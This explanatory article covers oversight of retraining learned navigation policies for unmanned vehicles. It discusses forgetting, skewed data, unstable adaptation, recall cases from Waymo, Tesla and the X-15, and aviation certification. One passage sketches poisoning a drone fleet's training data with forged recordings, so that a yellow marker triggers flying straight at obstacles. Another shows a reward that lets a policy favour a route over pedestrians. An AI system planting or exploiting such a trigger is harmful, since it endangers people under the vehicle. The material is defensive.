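# Unmanned vehicles that learn: overseeing changes to their navigation policies between missions

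## How an unmanned vehicle learns and what is changed between missions

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submersible that carries no crew. A remote operator may steer it, or it may follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Other unmanned vehicles steer at least partly by a learned policy. A policy is the rule that turns what the vehicle senses into a route, a manoeuvre or a control command. A learned policy comes from data, and is often a neural network whose internal numbers (its weights) a training program has adjusted. More data can change the weights again, either during a mission or on the ground before the next one. The change on the ground, called a between-mission update, creates an oversight problem because the vehicle was running its previous policy during the tests and operating hours that justified trusting it.

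### The layers of control

Engineers usually divide driving or flying into layers. The top layer, route planning, determines which places the vehicle visits and in what order. Guidance determines how to reach the next point, around obstacles and at the right height or depth. Stabilisation keeps the vehicle steady by adjusting motors or fins many times a second. *Challenges and Progress in Behavior-Based Adaptive Autonomy* (Balasuriya, Mayer and Fry, 2023) describes such an arrangement on an underwater vehicle. Its mission planner switches on behaviours such as travelling to a waypoint, holding a depth or avoiding an obstacle. Several behaviours run at once and make conflicting demands on the same thrusters and battery, so a motion manager picks one action at each moment and sends it to the vehicle's controllers.

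Learning can be used at any layer. Many route planners score the possible paths on a graph and search for the best one, but Balasuriya and colleagues also describe trained planners. Learned guidance often sets a target, such as a speed or a rate of turn, and leaves a conventional autopilot to reach it. Conventional controllers long handled stabilisation, but researchers have also flown learned ones. *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) describes flights in which standard firmware handled position and velocity while a learned policy controlled the aircraft's tilt, about 400 times a second. The researchers then cut the rotors in flight, let the aircraft fall for one to three seconds, and had the policy recover it.

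PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, passes each command through a chain of controllers for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, then divides the result among the motors. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced all of these steps with a single small network that takes in 15 numbers and outputs four motor commands. The team still used the ordinary controllers for takeoff and landing, and switched to the network only in mid-flight.

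The harm a bad update can do depends on which layer it changes. A bad update to the route planner sends a stable aircraft to the wrong place, and a remote pilot has some time to notice, but a bad update to the stabiliser can cause the loss of the aircraft in a second or two.

### Three ways to get a policy from data

In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write a policy as u = π(x, r), where π is a rule that takes the vehicle's current state x and a target r and returns a command u. Methods differ in how they produce π.

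In reinforcement learning, the vehicle or a simulation of it tries actions and a program scores the results. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total score, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Hegre and colleagues scored their simulated quadcopter on its errors in position and orientation, its speeds, the size of its motor commands and how abruptly those commands changed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that training does not protect anything the score leaves out.

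Learning by trial and reward also takes a great many trials. In The Robot Report's *How the Army is improving reinforcement learning for robots* (2020), the US Army researcher Alec Koppel spoke of thousands of years of simulated play and of how costly data from real ground robots is. Methods have since come to need much less training. Gao and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk in an hour on real hardware, and robot arms that learned assembly and cable routing in 25 to 50 minutes. Those results depended on easy recovery from failure, which is not possible with an aircraft. Offline reinforcement learning is better suited to updates between missions because it works from existing logs without new trials. But if no vehicle has ever flown close to a wall in a strong crosswind, the logs hold no evidence of what happens there.

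Imitation learning trains a policy on examples instead of a score. A person drives or flies the vehicle while the system records what the person sensed and did, and training fits the policy to reproduce that pairing. The policy can fail once it drifts slightly off the demonstrated path and reaches situations the person never showed. One remedy is to let the policy operate, have an expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and retrain on the enlarged set. In a variant, a human takes over when the policy struggles, so an intervention during a mission can serve as a safety measure at the time and as training data afterwards. A policy trained only on successful missions may never learn how to recover from errors.

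The remaining approach is to learn how the vehicle moves and leave the choice of command to a conventional method. Engineers fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and command. A controller uses the model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Some of these models also give a margin of error for each prediction, and Schoellig and colleagues show how a controller can use that margin to keep the vehicle away from a limit. The resulting guarantees hold only if the model's assumptions do. Their comparison of methods lists no intrinsic guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning. Refitting the model changes the vehicle's behaviour even though nobody has edited the control rule, so it counts as a policy change for oversight purposes.

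### Learned systems, learning systems and map updates

A learned system is trained before it operates and stays fixed during operation, while a learning system keeps changing its policy or model as it operates. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its work on AI, and several later disputes depend on it.

Watching a vehicle adapt is a poor way to tell whether it has a learned system or a learning system. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs*, Sönmez, Montecchio and colleagues (2025) trained a network offline to retune a standard flight controller by adjusting how strongly it reacts to errors. These settings change continually in flight, but the network that changes them stays fixed, so the aircraft has a learned system. It would have a learning system if the network's own weights also changed in response to the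 flight. Methods for doing that safely are covered under the case for constraining the learning itself.

Updating a vehicle's map does not change its policy. Gao and colleagues distinguish changes to a robot's estimates and memory from changes to its model's weights, since new observations can alter the next action without altering the weights. The underwater vehicle in Balasuriya's account dives and climbs to find the thermocline, a layer where temperature falls quickly and which can block sound, and then stays above it to communicate with a ship. It now knows where the layer is, but it follows the same rule as before. A drone whose map now shows a new crane will also take a new route under its old policy. A reviewer can check that update by comparing the map with the site. Changed weights contain no entries that can be checked this way, so the reviewer has to infer their effect from the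 vehicle's behaviour.

Retraining between missions falls between using a fixed policy and learning continuously. The vehicle's learned policy stays fixed during each flight. But with monthly updates, the vehicle will have had twelve policies over a year, and its behaviour may have changed as much as that of a system that learned continuously.

### Why anyone wants to change a working policy

The example used here and later is an invented operator with 20 inspection drones, each of which flies 5 hours a week around bridges and power lines. Together they fly 100 hours a week, or about 5,200 a year. The drones use a learned guidance policy with conventional stabilisation, and all 20 normally carry the same policy version.

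Even if a policy works well in its first summer, the drones will wear in different ways. Propellers chip, a camera mount shifts by a degree, or a replacement motor responds a little faster than the old one. A customer may also ask for a thermal camera. Hegre and colleagues weighed their 1.2 kg quadcopter to set up the training simulator, and adding a 0.3 kg camera would have made it a quarter heavier than the simulated version. Smaller errors also have noticeable effects. The team found that motor commands varied more between simulation and flight than position or velocity did, and attributed this to inaccurate estimates of how quickly the motors respond.

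Winter brings bare branches, low sun and wind that drains the battery faster than the planner predicts. Unfamiliar terrain is harder still, since the policy may have no relevant data. The clearest real case involves recognition, not navigation. According to Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), the US Navy has awarded a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that retrains the mine-detection models of its underwater drones. A Domino executive gave the example of vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that must then find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz, where a model that had not been retrained would be of little use.

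### The cycle between two missions

*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for tracking successive robot policies, describes the cycle as a sequence: recorded attempts, reviewed data, frozen dataset, training run, candidate policy, evaluation and release decision. Its developers tested it on robot arms, but little in the sequence is specific to arms. The table adapts the sequence to the invented fleet. The current policy is the version in use, and the candidate policy is the one proposed to replace it.

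| Step | Who decides | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Record the mission | Engineer, who sets what the drone logs | Sensor data, commands and interventions, marked with the policy version |
| Retrieve and select data | Data engineer | Flights admitted, set aside or rejected, with reasons |
| Retrain | Training engineer | Frozen dataset, code version, parent policy |
| Compare candidate with current policy | Test engineer | Results of both on the same tests, including anything that got worse |
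| Approve | Safety manager, who had no part in the training | Signed decision to release, hold or collect more data |
| Load | Maintenance technician | Full configuration of each drone |
| Fly and monitor | Remote pilot | Flight log with active version, alarms and takeovers |
| Roll back | Safety manager; the pilot may ground a drone at once | Reason, restored configuration, result of a check flight |

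The choice of recordings for the dataset matters because the next policy learns from them. In *RoboLineage*, AI agents review each recording first and send doubtful ones to a person. In a test on 500 recorded attempts, 194 of which human experts had rejected as training data, the full review process let through 2.1% of the rejects, or about four recordings. A vision-language model that only watched the video let through 16%, or about 31. Table-top tasks tend to end in view of a camera with a clear success or failure. An hour of slightly awkward flying is harder to grade, so the fleet's operator would have to measure its own error rate. The system also keeps the failures it excludes from training, because they show where the data are sparse.

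At the comparison step, the whole candidate needs testing, including skills that nobody meant to change. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) takes this approach, and after adoption its system also revises the notes its planning software had stored about the old policy's habits. The invented fleet would need the same revision if its route planner had learned to allow extra room for a policy that used to turn wide. Comparisons are also clearer when the missions stay the same. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) proposes a loop of deploying, measuring, learning and repeating in which the missions get harder each time. That is a sensible way to build capability, but a candidate's score on the harder mission shows little about whether it beats its predecessor unless both fly that mission.

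An approved policy must still be loaded onto a drone. Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing a version from activating it on a particular robot, and several versions may be flying at once for a time. Loading can introduce errors because other software must convert the network's numerical outputs into physical commands. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) shows that the same weights with a different conversion amount to a different policy. It proposes checking the conversion before operation. Failing the check is strong evidence that something is wrong, but passing it satisfies only one of many conditions. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a different work from Gao and colleagues' survey, gives a fuller list for a fleet of laboratory robots. Its release manifest covers the weights, sensor data processing, command units and scaling, controller settings, firmware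 and supported hardware. It also ties each robot to its own calibration, so technicians cannot copy calibration between robots merely because their parts have the same name.

For the same reason, rolling back means restoring the whole earlier configuration, then checking it. It also depends on detecting the problem. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes an experiment with three regressions (behaviour made worse by an update) planted in each of four runs. The system released every candidate and went back to the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all the regressions in three runs but none in the fourth, where the drops stayed inside the 15% margin. Even a successful rollback comes after the worse policy has been in service, and it cannot undo damage from a collision, so the paper recommends a check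 before release, with rollback as a backup.

Updating a vehicle's software between missions can take anywhere from hours to months. Taylor (2024), in Military Embedded Systems, reported that updating the Lionfish, a US underwater vehicle, once meant pulling out the software, mailing it to engineers and getting it back six months later. Domino claims to have cut the retraining of mine-detection models from as much as six months to days. The fastest example is the X-62A, a modified fighter with a safety system that can take control from the AI. It also carries pilots, a safeguard that few operators of unmanned vehicles have. In Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official on the December 2022 tests said that the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. According to a later account from Edwards AFB, over 100,000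 lines of flight-critical software changed across 21 test flights.

People hold roughly four positions on how often the policy should be updated and what safeguards it needs. The first is to keep the policy fixed during operation and have an authority certify each new version before vehicles use it. The second is to update often, releasing each version to a few vehicles first and widening its use as evidence comes in. The third is to rely less on proving the policy itself and more on a trusted monitor that hands control to a simpler backup near a safety limit. The fourth is to restrict the learning so that no update can take the vehicle's behaviour outside bounds that engineers set in advance.

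## What can go wrong when the policy changes

Operators usually judge a policy by its mission scores, such as the share of inspections completed, the time and battery each inspection took, and the number of collisions. These scores cover only the missions flown and the outcomes someone chose to count. The scores can hold steady or improve even when an update weakens a behaviour that none of those missions needed, or causes a harm they don't measure.

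Researchers have produced several of the failures below in simulation, but public records of real vehicles are harder to interpret. The X-15 research aircraft broke up in 1967 after a fault in a hand-designed control system. Tesla withdrew a driver-assistance release in 2021 because of an ordinary software bug. Waymo recalled its driverless taxis in 2025 after changing a prediction component, and its recall filing does not make clear whether that component was learned. None of the three is a clear example of retraining that made a learned policy dangerous, but they show how a change to one part of a working vehicle can lead to harm, and how long people can take to notice.

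### Forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of weights. Training on new data adjusts these weights to reduce the error on that data, and ordinary training does nothing to preserve skills that the new data don't require. The network can therefore lose behaviour it learned earlier, and this loss is called forgetting.

In an invented example, the inspection drone's policy has a single weight, w, which begins at 1. The drone starts to turn away from an obstacle at 10w metres. The operator then trains the policy on data from a long period of flights along open stretches of power line with no obstacles. As in many real training programs, the training includes a small penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting to noise. If the data included obstacles, a smaller w would cause late turns and a larger error, and training would push w back up. Without obstacles, only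 the penalty acts on w, and it shrinks w by 5% at each update. After n updates, the drone starts to turn at 10 × 0.95ⁿ metres.

| Updates | w | Drone starts to turn at | Missions completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 m | 100% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 7.7 m | 100% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 m | 100% |
| 14 | 0.49 | 4.9 m | 100% |

If the drone needs 6 metres to get round an obstacle at its usual speed, the tenth update leaves it slightly less than that. The scores stay perfect because they come from the same missions that cause the forgetting.

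Comparing each candidate with the current policy may not help either, even if the test includes an obstacle. Each version turns 5% later than the one before, so a reviewer who allows a 10% difference each time will approve all 14. If the reviewer instead compared each candidate with the original policy, the third, which turns at 8.6 metres, would exceed the 10% limit.

Real networks have thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight shows the turning distance. A network may also lose a learned behaviour suddenly. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) reports that policies in small grid-world simulations forgot safety constraints even when training penalised changes to important weights. Engineers often mix old recordings into the new data to prevent this, but that protects only against hazards in the recordings they kept.

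### Unrepresentative mission data

A season without obstacles is an extreme case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those the vehicle meets. Mission logs are rarely a fair sample of the conditions a vehicle could meet. Operators cancel flights in bad weather, so the logs contain little of it. The current policy keeps the vehicle well away from bridge cables, so its logs contain no close passes. Data reviewers discard messy recordings, and a remote pilot who takes over early keeps the worst moments out of the log.

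Suppose a fleet flew only 1% of last year's missions in strong gusts. The current policy completes 98% of its missions in calm air and 95% in gusts. A candidate policy retrained on the year's logs completes 99% in calm air but only 70% in gusts. On last year's mix of missions, the candidate still completes more overall, 98.7% against 98.0%, although it fails six times as often in gusts. In winter, when gusts affect a fifth of missions, the candidate would complete about 93% overall and the current policy about 97%.

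Reporting the scores separately for each condition would expose this problem if the drones had recorded the wind, but it would miss problems with conditions nobody logged, such as glare from wet steel. Each condition also needs enough flights. If a condition occurs in 1% of a 200-mission test set, its score is based on two flights, which are too few to distinguish a 70% completion rate from a 95% one.

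### A reward that omits a hazard

The reward in reinforcement learning may leave out something the operator cares about. In another invented case, the drone earns one point for each clear photograph, loses half a point for each percent of battery used, and loses many points for a collision. The usual route yields 40 photographs and uses 30% of the battery, which scores 25 points. During training in simulation, the policy finds a lower route along a public footpath that yields 44 photographs and uses 24% of the battery, which scores 32. The reward includes no penalty for flying close to people's heads, so training favours the footpath.

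More data would not correct this, because the log would record flights over the footpath as successes. If the operator's mission score counts the same things as the reward, it would rise, and a reviewer might approve the candidate because of the behaviour that makes it dangerous.

An engineer who spots the omission can add a penalty, but then has to choose its size. If the penalty is 2 points for each person the drone passes over, the footpath route still scores higher with three people on the path, by 26 points to 25. It scores lower only when there are four or more. Training will still favor a hazardous route whenever the points gained exceed the penalty. Some engineers therefore prefer to treat such hazards as limits that the policy may not cross, whatever the gain.

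### Unsafe trial actions

Learning by trial means taking actions whose results are uncertain. A drone learning how closely it can follow a cable has to fly some passes closer than its engineers know to be safe. Training in simulation or from existing logs avoids those passes, but a candidate policy's first real flight on any vehicle is still a trial.

Ordinary scores tend to miss dangerous flying during training because operators score the finished policy. By then, the intermediate versions that flew badly are gone, along with the evidence of how close they came to an accident. Averages also hide near misses. If one training flight in 1,000 passes within half a metre of a cable without touching it, the collision count doesn't change and the average distance barely does. Wang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *AERIS*, simulated a group of communication drones and found that under partly trained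 controllers, the drones came too close to one another before the controllers became useful. They also found that with random trial actions, the communication score stayed roughly steady while the drones' sensing failed more often.

### Unstable adaptation

Adaptation is a feedback loop. The system measures an error and changes itself to reduce it, and the next measurement reflects the change. If the correction is too strong, the error can grow.

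Suppose a drone lands 10 cm to the left of the centre of a pad one metre wide, and each between-mission update corrects the landing error. If the error is e and the strength of the correction is k, the next error is (1 − k)e. An update with k = 1 removes the error, and repeated updates with any k between 0 and 2 shrink it. But if engineers tuned the correction for a heavier drone and k is 2.2 for this one, the drone next lands 12 cm to the right, then 14 cm to the left, then 17 cm to the right, and so on. After the ninth update it lands 52 cm from the centre, off the pad. A score that records only whether the drone landed on the pad would be perfect for the first eight updates.

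The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened to a crewed rocket plane, the X-15. On the first two X-15s, the pilot could select the control system's gains, which set how strongly it reacted to errors. The third had the MH-96, an adaptive system that adjusted the gains automatically during flight. On 15 November 1967, the third aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace accident up to that time to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

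The trouble began with an experimental probe on the wingtip, not with the adaptive system. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the probe's motor began to arc one minute after the aircraft's release and disturbed its electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported malfunction lights and the loss of two of his stabilising dampers. Ground controllers saw erratic data but kept assuring him that he was on course. The aircraft drifted sideways, and about four minutes after release Adams reported a spin.

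The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed it, and that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They also conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

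Engineers had written the MH-96's rule for adjusting gains, so this control fault did not come from training on data. It is still relevant to learned policies because a good flight record had not removed a known weakness. Engineers knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and they had seen problems on the ground when control surfaces could not move as fast as the system commanded. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports evaluations of the system up to 354,200 feet, the greatest height the X-15 programme reached. The earlier flights had not combined an electrical disturbance, a spin and a steep dive with the system still engaged.

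Simulation can reproduce that combination. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky recreated the behaviour with a detailed model of the aircraft and its original controller. But they knew which accident they were looking for, while a team testing a new controller has to guess which failures to look for.

### Mismatch between a new policy and unchanged components

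Engineers tune the parts of a vehicle to work together, so a new policy can pass all its own tests and still cause problems when an unchanged component responds to it differently. For example, a safety monitor may have alarm limits that suit the old policy's speed.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported a fault of this kind to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking a priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car on while the bus still had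 its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The filing does not disclose whether Waymo had retrained a neural network or rewritten conventional code, so the case is not a confirmed failure of a learned policy. The mismatch would be the same either way. The older feature had not produced this behaviour before the August release.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. A recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

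A score based on completed trips and collisions would have missed all of this. The failures were also rare among ordinary encounters. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If there were at least 2,000 a week, even three dozen failures in eight weeks would be no more than about 0.2% of encounters. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations, so the school district had evidence independent of Waymo's monitoring.

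Violations continued after the fix, but the early counts are hard to interpret. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that a lawyer for the Austin school district counted five after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. By late January the district had recorded 23 violations in total. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported a spokesman's statement that violations had continued after the December recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, but that was three months before the August release, so the release may not account for all of them.

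One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, records that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even a fully effective fix to the conflict between the prediction method and the older feature might not prevent this kind of violation.

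NHTSA has not settled whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after the company reported the fix complete. The query will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

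Waymo also maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and Peña pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how often those drivers encountered school buses. Even if Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, the August release could still have made them worse than they were before, and the company's filing indicates that it did.

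### Corrupted and poisoned data

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour if its training data wrongly matches what the vehicle sensed with what it did. In a hypothetical case, a software fault stamps each camera image 0.2 seconds too early on a drone flying at 5 metres per second. A human pilot starts each turn 10 metres from an obstacle, but the fault pairs the start of the turn with an image taken 0.2 seconds later, when the obstacle was 9 metres away. A policy trained to imitate these recordings learns to turn a metre late, even though every recorded flight was safe.

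If the engineers test the candidate policy against other recordings from the same drones, its commands will match them well, because the test data contain the same error. A flight near a real obstacle, with an independent measurement of distance, would expose the error. Mislabelled outcomes and data from a damaged sensor or the wrong vehicle can distort training in the same way.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Suppose someone with access to the invented fleet's storage adds 20 hours of forged recordings to the 5,200 hours collected in a year. The forgeries show normal flying except near a particular yellow marker, where the drone flies straight towards whatever is in front of it. They make up less than 0.4% of the data, but a network may learn to associate the marker with flying straight ahead if the forgeries are consistent and no other recording contradicts them.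 Test missions contain no yellow markers, so the candidate policy scores as well as one trained on clean data. The attacker could later trigger the learned behaviour by putting a marker on a pylon.

Reviewing recordings for quality gives limited protection against forged ones. The low error rate in *RoboLineage* was measured on attempts that were poor by accident, but an attacker can make forged recordings look good. The operator also has to establish where each recording came from and whether anyone altered it before it reached the training program.

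### One bad update reaching a whole fleet

A software fault is present on every vehicle that carries the version, and the same conditions will trigger it on all of them, whereas propellers and bearings wear out at different times on different drones. If a new policy navigates poorly when there is frost on the camera, the hypothetical operator could have 20 drones in trouble on the same cold morning.

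Using the same policy version on every drone also weakens backup arrangements. Suppose the operator sends two drones on an urgent inspection, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both drones fail in about 1 in 10,000 such inspections. If a shared policy fault causes all the failures, both fail in about 1 in 100. Each drone's success rate is 99% in either case, so scoring drones individually doesn't reveal the difference.

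Tesla's October 2021 release of version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving (Beta) shows that a software fault can spread quickly and that a company can also withdraw it quickly. The release went to cars testing the driver-assistance system, which did not make them autonomous (Claims Journal, 2021). The new software could interrupt communication between two onboard chips when a car left a standby mode in which one chip was asleep. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the neural networks that processed video on that chip then ran less consistently and produced false velocities for other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked hard for no reason.

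Tesla's account describes an ordinary software fault. The networks' output became unreliable because the software around them had changed, and nothing in the account suggests that training had made the networks worse. A test of the networks alone could therefore have passed.

Tesla released the software late on Saturday 23 October, and reports from drivers arrived the next morning. Within hours the company cancelled pending installations. On affected cars it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers had reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, and Tesla began sending out a fix on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and all but 17 had the fix or a later version when Tesla filed its report on 29 October. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

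This speed was possible because sudden braking is hard to miss, each car had a driver who could report it, and almost every car could receive new software within days. Waymo's school-bus fault was less obvious and took weeks to trace. An underwater vehicle on a long mission may be out of contact. Tesla's emergency measures also carried a risk, because cars with automatic braking switched off went without a safety function until they received the correction. Tesla described the release as going to a limited early-access group, but it put the fault in more than 11,000 cars.

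### When an unchanged policy becomes unsafe

A policy can become unsafe without any change to its weights, so refusing every update would prevent only the failures that updates cause. *Physical AI* notes that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that several changes at once make the problem hard to trace.

Suppose the invented drone turns for home when its battery gauge reads 25%. A new battery gives 30 minutes of flight, so the drone has 7.5 minutes left. The trip home from the far end of a bridge takes 5 minutes in summer and 6.5 minutes against a winter wind. After a year the battery holds 80% of its original charge, so the same 25% reading leaves only 6 minutes. The drone could still get home with a worn battery in summer or a new one in winter, but with a worn battery in winter it falls half a minute short. This could happen even if the policy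 had never failed before.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble when their surroundings changed. In December 2025, they froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power failure put traffic lights out, according to Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026). In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. The other followed a collision and concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Roadworks and hand signals are not new, but each changes the rules on a road that the car may have driven many times.

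A weakness can also last through years of service. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow a car and then drive it into standing water on a higher-speed road, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's recall report covers systems dating from March 2022 to April 2026. Waymo released new software during those four years, so the weakness persisted through successive versions. Keeping the 2022 version would not have removed it.

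A third choice is to keep the policy and narrow its operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle may be used. Waymo made operational changes in April 2026 while still developing a remedy for the flooding problem. In November, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on the closed-lane fix. The invented operator could keep drones with worn batteries away from the far end of the bridge in winter. That is quicker and easier to check than retraining, but the far end would go uninspected until the drones get new batteries or a new policy.

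The operator has to notice changed conditions in time to respond to them. A policy update arrives on a known date and prompts tests, but battery wear and seasonal changes do not prompt a review. The operator therefore has to schedule checks of the unchanged policy, with current batteries and weather, even when nobody has proposed a new one.

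## The case for freezing the policy in operation and certifying each version

Civil aviation authorities have long approved one exact version of any software that could endanger an aircraft, and anyone who wants to change it must first show that the changed version is safe too. People who hold the first of the four positions want to apply the same rule to learned policies and count each retrained policy as a new version.

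### How aviation certifies conventional software

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets its safety requirements. Engineers build the case for it in a set order. The guideline ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft's systems, and a second guideline, DO-178C, covers their software. Regulators require much less of most small drones, but the full process is easiest to follow on a simple product. Suppose the invented inspection drone had to go through it with a hand-written obstacle-avoidance program.

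The engineers begin by listing what could go wrong with each function and how much harm would follow. If the drone fails to turn away from a cable, it could fall on someone, whereas a needless turn only spoils a photograph. Aviation sorts such failures into five classes, from "catastrophic" to "no safety effect", and the class determines an assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the development team at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The level determines how hard the team must look for mistakes, and is not a failure rate.

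The team then writes the requirements, deriving each from the one before. The drone must not hit fixed obstacles. It needs 6 metres to get round one, so the team adds a margin and requires the turn to start at least 8 metres away. At 5 metres per second, with 20 distance checks a second, the drone travels 25 cm between checks. The program must therefore command a turn when the measured distance drops below 8.5 metres, which allows for the delay and some sensor error.

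Programmers then write the code, and the team records which lines carry out which requirement. This record, called traceability, helps the team find requirements that have not been implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which may make the aircraft do something nobody asked for. Developers must also show by testing that the software satisfies each requirement, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains, and that it copes with equipment failures and invalid inputs. One such test for the drone would cut off the distance sensor in mid-approach. The team also measures which parts of the code run during the tests. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

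Finally, the team stores the code, compiler, settings and test results under one identifier. This practice, called configuration control, lets a mechanic confirm that a particular drone carries the approved version.

These records let engineers limit the work on a later change to the parts it affects. If the team raises the distance at which the vehicle starts to turn from 8.5 metres to 9.5, the trace links lead to one requirement, one line of code, a handful of tests and perhaps the battery planner, because earlier turns lengthen routes. The engineers renew the evidence for those parts and keep the rest.

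### Where a learned policy breaks the chain

A team that trains a policy can still require it to turn at least 8 metres from an obstacle, but cannot derive the weights from that requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats this as the feature that sets AI apart. Conventional assurance assumes a designer can explain every part of a design. With a learned policy, training produces the lowest level of the design, the weights, without the links to the levels above.

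Even a small network, with 15 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 4 outputs, has 5,444 adjustable numbers. An engineer can print them all but won't find the 8-metre rule in any one of them, because many of them contribute to every command, whether or not an obstacle is near. The single-weight drone in the earlier example was an exception, since anyone could read its turning distance from that weight.

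Measuring which code the tests have run no longer helps either. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them on. One test flight in open air can run every line, so the team could have complete code coverage without learning how the drone behaves near a cable, because that behaviour depends on the weights.

For updates between missions, the most serious loss is in the analysis of changes. Retraining on winter flights may shift all 5,444 numbers slightly, and the engineers cannot use trace links to show that the turn at 8 metres is unaffected. They cannot simply carry over the old test results, so a small correction may need as much new evidence as a large one.

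The FAA still expects conventional methods to work for the hardware and software that run the network, provided that engineers trace them to the network's definition instead of to the higher requirements. With these methods, the drone's makers could show that it computes exactly the policy that came out of training and catch the kind of conversion error described earlier, but they could not show that the policy is good. Conventional failure analysis also works less well, because it starts from a list of the ways a part can go wrong, and the FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify those ways for a learned component.

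Traceability never guaranteed safety. Engineers could read the gain-adjusting rule in the X-15's MH-96 and knew that it tended to oscillate, but the aircraft was still lost. A program can also be fully traceable to a wrong requirement. Still, people can find some mistakes before a flight by reading the rules, and they need another way to find mistakes in a learned policy.

### What learning in flight takes away

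A frozen policy at least gives engineers a fixed object to test. If each drone in the invented fleet adjusted its weights once a minute, the fleet would produce 6,000 versions in a week of 100 flying hours, and the 20 drones would start to differ from one another on their first flights. No authority could approve those versions one by one. The FAA concludes that assurance for systems that learn in operation would have to cover the learning itself.

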